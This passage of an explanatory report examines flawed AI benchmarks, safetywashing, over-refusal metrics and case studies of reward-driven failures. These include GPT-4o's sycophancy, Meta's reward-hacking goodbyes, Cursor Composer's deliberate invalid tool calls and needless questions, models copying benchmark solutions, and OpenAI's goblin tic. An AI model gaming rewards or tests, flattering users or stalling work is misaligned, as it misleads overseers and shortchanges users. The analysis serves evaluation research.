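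OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Frontier models' pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 the company published an audit of it too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final judgement, marking 200 tasks as broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the benchmark, and the audit's estimate of about 30% lies between them. The estimate may be too low, since nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth.

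Models scored as high as 80.3% even though about 30% of the tasks were broken, so they must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which the engineers considered the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' stored history. An outsider's audit of the entire set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, classed 15% to 24% of tasks as unsolvable. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

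FrontierMath avoids much of the contamination problem because its operator, Epoch AI, keeps nearly all the questions private. Mathematicians wrote and vetted the questions, but in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 questions corrected and 12 removed after human review, leaving 338.

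Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays posts in which Epoch AI reported that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. When an answer key is wrong, most good models lose the same points, so the errors matter little to a developer who only wants to know which model is better. They matter much more when a developer compares the score with a fixed threshold for dangerous capability, because they make the model look weaker than it is.

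### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A correct answer key doesn't settle what a safety score means. A model may do better on a safety benchmark only because it is generally more capable. To test this, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on a range of ability tests. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores along which the models varied most. This combination explained about 70% of the variation, and they used it as a measure of general capability. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer:

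| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded by an AI judge | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear context | Stereotypes, when the text gives the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous context | Stereotypes, when it doesn't | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
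| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks behave much like additional capability tests. More capable models did worse on the last safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while scores on tests of how a model tends to behave may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring it.

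The formula for the score can matter as much as the questions. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. On the same multiple-choice questions, one common measure of calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had a 20.1% correlation.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But a developer can't cite a higher score as evidence that its safety training worked, because a larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

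*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Two safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. In some cases, results were more similar between benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, than between benchmarks that shared a concept. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other tests of bias, which fits Ren and colleagues' result for questions with a clear context. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

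Weak agreement between these benchmarks could mean that some are invalid, or that their designers reasonably define "bias" or "refusal" in different ways. In either case, a good score on one is poor evidence of how a model would do on another.

### Harmful compliance and needless refusal

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only harmful answers. Developers therefore also use prompt sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench to measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Combining both kinds of error into a single score is again misleading, because the score doesn't show how many of each the model made.

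Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found an example in R-Judge, which asks models to label 571 records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1. Its precision is 0.527, the share of records that are unsafe, so

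$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.527 \times 1}{0.527 + 1} \approx 0.690$$

That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, no better than guessing.

AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and counts how much of each one the agent completes, so its score doesn't separate refusing from failing. Of the 18 models with results on three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B looked safest on AgentHarm, at 0.89 out of 1, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. This small model may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it couldn't carry out the tasks.

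Wang, Han and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) among 18 models between how well a model did on AgentHarm and how well it recognised harmless records. Their initial result from seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. Claims that safety training must cause needless refusals therefore need evidence from more than a handful of models.

Reporting both error rates is better than averaging them. Suppose model A answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 10% of harmless ones, while model B answers 6% and refuses 2%. B has the lower average error rate (4% versus 6%). If one request in a thousand is harmful, then over a million requests B refuses about 80,000 fewer harmless ones than A but gives 40 more harmful answers. Whether B is preferable depends on how serious those answers are, since they could contain insults or instructions for a weapon. Refusal tests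 often use harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, so refusal rates in real use should be lower, but developers still have to weigh one kind of error against the other.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test only one exchange at a time. Such tests can miss a lot, because adaptive or multi-turn attacks on MAI-Thinking-1 succeeded about six times as often as a single simple change to the prompt. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test.

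### Hidden, fresh, realistic and independent tests

Hiding the questions is the most direct protection against contamination. It works best if developers also avoid acting on the scores, because a developer who adjusts each new model after seeing its score on the same hidden test is again selecting by that score. Tülu 3's developers left some benchmarks unseen until the recipe was final. Some developers may also have access to hidden questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, since outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro's public tasks but not FrontierMath's private ones.

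When benchmark questions have to be public, whoever publishes them can add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the dataset and remove it from their training data. This depends on every developer filtering for the string, and on nobody reposting the questions without it.

Testing a model on new questions prevents it from relying on memorised answers. It also removes the luck that inflates a score when developers select the highest of several results. The difficulty of new questions varies, though, so a higher score from one month to the next may only reflect easier questions. Developers can also still train a model for a familiar style of question, as Llama 4's results on the Arena illustrate.

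Tests drawn from real use can still be faulty. The SWE-bench tasks came from real software projects, and OpenAI traces many of their faults to that origin, because maintainers had written the tests to check one particular change that they had already discussed at length. Realistic tests also need a fair sample of real use, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easiest to get.

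OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, as in GDPval. This costs more and brings back the weaknesses of human review, such as a preference for longer answers. Keeping the questions private also doesn't stop developers from training models on similar ones. NVIDIA, for example, trained a specialist model on tasks chosen for their resemblance to GDPval.

Independent evaluators can prevent selective reporting, but only if they decide which model to test and publish every result. LMArena was independent of Meta, yet Meta chose the version that voters saw. The misleading rank became obvious only after LMArena tested the standard version. Independent evaluators will still get faulty results if the benchmark they use is flawed.

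A developer could use public benchmarks to choose a checkpoint, then have an outside group test that checkpoint once on hidden questions. The hidden test would need to be large, because with 500 questions and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about four points, which is too wide to confirm the gains of one or two points that developers often report.

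## Evidence from deployed models: when one reward goes wrong

Release tests detect only the faults they measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that did well in its release tests but flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the failure in more detail than developers usually give.

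### How the GPT-4o update reached users

OpenAI often tests small training changes separately, then combines them into one updated model. The April update combined changes to how the company used feedback, memory and recent data, among others. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users, like paid raters, sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

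The company didn't publish the reward weights, but a constructed example shows how a new reward can do this even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the primary reward has weight 1 and the thumbs reward has weight $w$, the candid answer leads by $1 - 2w$. With $w = 0.4$ it leads by 0.2 points, but with $w = 0.6$ it trails by 0.2, and training favours the flattering answer.

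Testing each change separately can miss such a reversal. If the candid answer leads by 1 point and three changes each cut that lead by 0.4, any one change leaves it ahead by 0.6, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. This matches OpenAI's suspicion that changes that had each looked beneficial made the model sycophantic when combined.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks and that the policy could easily over-optimise against it. His claim that RL with several rewards always optimises the simplest one is too strong, but the same tendency appeared in controlled experiments.

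The update then went through OpenAI's usual review:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly of harm by malicious users | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
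| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

The numbers were favourable, but the testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched the model because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said the winning candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said this team had opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion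 took place outside formal testing, but in that case OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and the testers' unease was one of the few unfavourable ones. But the favourable signals weren't independent of training. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the company was partly testing the model on the feedback it had just used as a reward. A model that had learned to win clicks through flattery would do well in both training and the A/B tests. The expert testers compared the model's behaviour with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Their judgement was vaguer than a click rate, but less likely to favour flattery. A check can also lose its independence by accident. OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that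 some graders had seen reasoning text that was meant to stay out of the reward.

### Rollback and changes to the review

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much focus on short-term feedback.

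The restored version, from late March, had a similar fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that these included the March one. OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. If that version was already sycophantic, the April changes can explain only the increase since then.

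OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Testers' concerns can therefore stop a release instead of only being weighed against other results, though this may also block good models. Lambert notes that models that feel odd are common, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers' concerns turn out to be groundless.

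The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Still, OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. It has also retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*.

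The GPT-4o case has advantages over laboratory experiments because ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time and the investigators could examine the real training process. But most of the account comes from the developer, which called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward. Developers tend to write such accounts only after a visible failure, so if testers had felt equally uneasy about several earlier updates that turned out fine, the public would probably not know. The case is good evidence that this kind of failure can get through a large developer's review, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how much of the flattery came from the thumbs reward.

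### Meta's live test of a reward from users

A study at Meta, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), provides the comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only how much weight they gave to users' reactions. They used the heart, or Love reaction, that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot. They trained a reward model on a million responses to predict which would receive a heart.

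They combined this Love reward with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both trained on annotators' preferences. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions in live use, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
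| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

About one response in a thousand received a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million responses. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and about 1% to 19% for the moderate one.

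The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same, but their shares of the total weight fell, from 70% in the baseline to 54% in the aggressive version for helpfulness, and from 30% to 23% for safety. Han and colleagues report that the aggressive version lost 16% in helpfulness, but that percentage depends on the score's zero point, which is arbitrary. If the reward model is accurate, the loss is real but modest. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time.

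The aggressive version also learned to earn reward by saying goodbye too early. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. When one user typed gibberish several times, the model said goodbye after each message. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

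The goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% increases total hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed. It is harder to say whether that tone is an improvement. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a user may want reassurance more than accuracy. The Love reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

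Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, but the share of its responses containing "bye" had already risen by 1.3 percentage points. That was more than 60% of the rise in the aggressive version, while the gain in hearts was only about a third of the aggressive version's.

Each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so the other rewards didn't prevent this. The helpfulness model would probably have marked down a goodbye in reply to "hello", but it didn't score the prompts on which the policy was learning to earn hearts. The Love reward also penalised some proper refusals, since users seldom give hearts to refusals. Filtering its training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward to correct the bias, again on separate prompts. For future work, the researchers suggest rewarding Love only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. Both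 scores would then apply to the same response, much as they do with a gate.

Han and colleagues also propose using the Love reward model to help approve releases. Across ten earlier models, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests, but those models hadn't been trained directly for Love. The aggressive version's average score was 33% above the baseline's, so a check based on that score would have approved the model with the clearest reward hacking. They recommend using the reward model only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

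The three versions differed only in the Love weight, so the study is much better evidence of cause than OpenAI's account. But its main measure of success was the same reaction used in training, and it didn't report whether people were better off.

### When users can tell that something is wrong

User behaviour works better as a reward when people can check the result. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, the code editor company, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often.

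Composer found loopholes too. Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

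Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use because real users want to finish their work and will object. This is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when someone runs it, but less so for flattery, which earned GPT-4o good results in its A/B test with users. Even Cursor didn't rely on complaints alone and caught the needless questions through monitoring.

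### How one personality's reward spread goblins

Users of GPT-4o objected within days, but a milder fault can last through several models, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, though this didn't seem alarming at the time.

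The words became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin" in them. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common with Nerdy as without it.

The system prompt explained some of this but not the growth from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts on the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than outputs without them. The company didn't report how large the difference was, but in RL a small, consistent preference can be enough to make a model use such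 words more often.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. The habit then entered later training data because OpenAI reused model-written responses for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

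OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

Ordinary checks were poorly suited to this fault because a rater, reward model or AI judge usually scores one response at a time. One goblin in an answer may be charming, and the fault is how often goblins appear across many answers. Such a habit can also grow slowly. If 1% of answers contain a goblin and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.5, the share after five rounds is only about 7%.

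OpenAI has stronger evidence of the cause here than in the GPT-4o case, because it examined the reward's scores directly and tracked the habit in both settings during training. But it didn't report retraining a model without the reward, so we don't know what share of the goblins that reward caused.

### Why separate stages did not contain the habit

Even when a reward applies to only one personality, every update changes weights that the model uses in all its conversations. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study prompted partly by the goblin case, tested how far a habit spreads. It used SFT to teach two small models four habits, including mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts.

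How much a habit spread to other prompts depended on the prompt used in training. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and 50.5% with other prompts. Habits spread less when the training prompt put the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation between this distance and how confined the habit stayed to the training prompt was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

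Earlier training also mattered. When the researchers trained a Qwen model to be sycophantic under particular prompts, it was normally sycophantic 20.7 percentage points more often under those prompts than elsewhere. That gap shrank to 7.4 points if they had first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt. How widely a habit spreads can therefore depend on an earlier stage that taught something unrelated, so developers can't safely judge a training stage in isolation.

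Zhao and colleagues could largely contain the goblins by adding a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss for the new habit, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, $\pi$ is the model being trained and $s_0$ is the default setting with no added system prompt. This penalty applies where the habit shouldn't appear, whereas the usual KL penalty applies to the prompts that earn the reward. The share of answers with goblins fell from 50.5% to 6.1% under other prompts and rose slightly, to 64.0%, under the training prompt. No one has published a test of the method on a model of ChatGPT's size.

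Such a penalty doesn't help once a developer copies the model's answers into general training data, and later training stages may not remove what a model learns from them. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* found that two Gemini models given only SFT after pretraining behaved much like the production versions on a range of safety tests. The paper doesn't claim that this holds for other model families.

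Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering the data, the obvious remedy, often works badly. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, varying which model had written the answers. Gemini models tend to doubt that the year is 2026. Flash still did so after training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but mostly stopped after training on the original answers in Olmo 3's data, which came from other companies' models.

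The researchers then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on the habit, but replacing only those answers with Olmo's removed it. The researchers found the same pattern for a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test, this time with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

It is unclear why the habits survive filtering. Milder examples may remain in the data, or the cause may be subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by a model that has it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a model that developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences from a model that had one. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that needs less compute. Google DeepMind considers subliminal learning an unlikely explanation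 for its results, because the two Gemini models started from different initial weights.

If the goblin habit behaves like the Gemini habits, filtering out answers with creature words would reduce it less than replacing them with answers from a model without the habit. Replacing them would be difficult for OpenAI, because its recent models had all picked up the habit to some degree.
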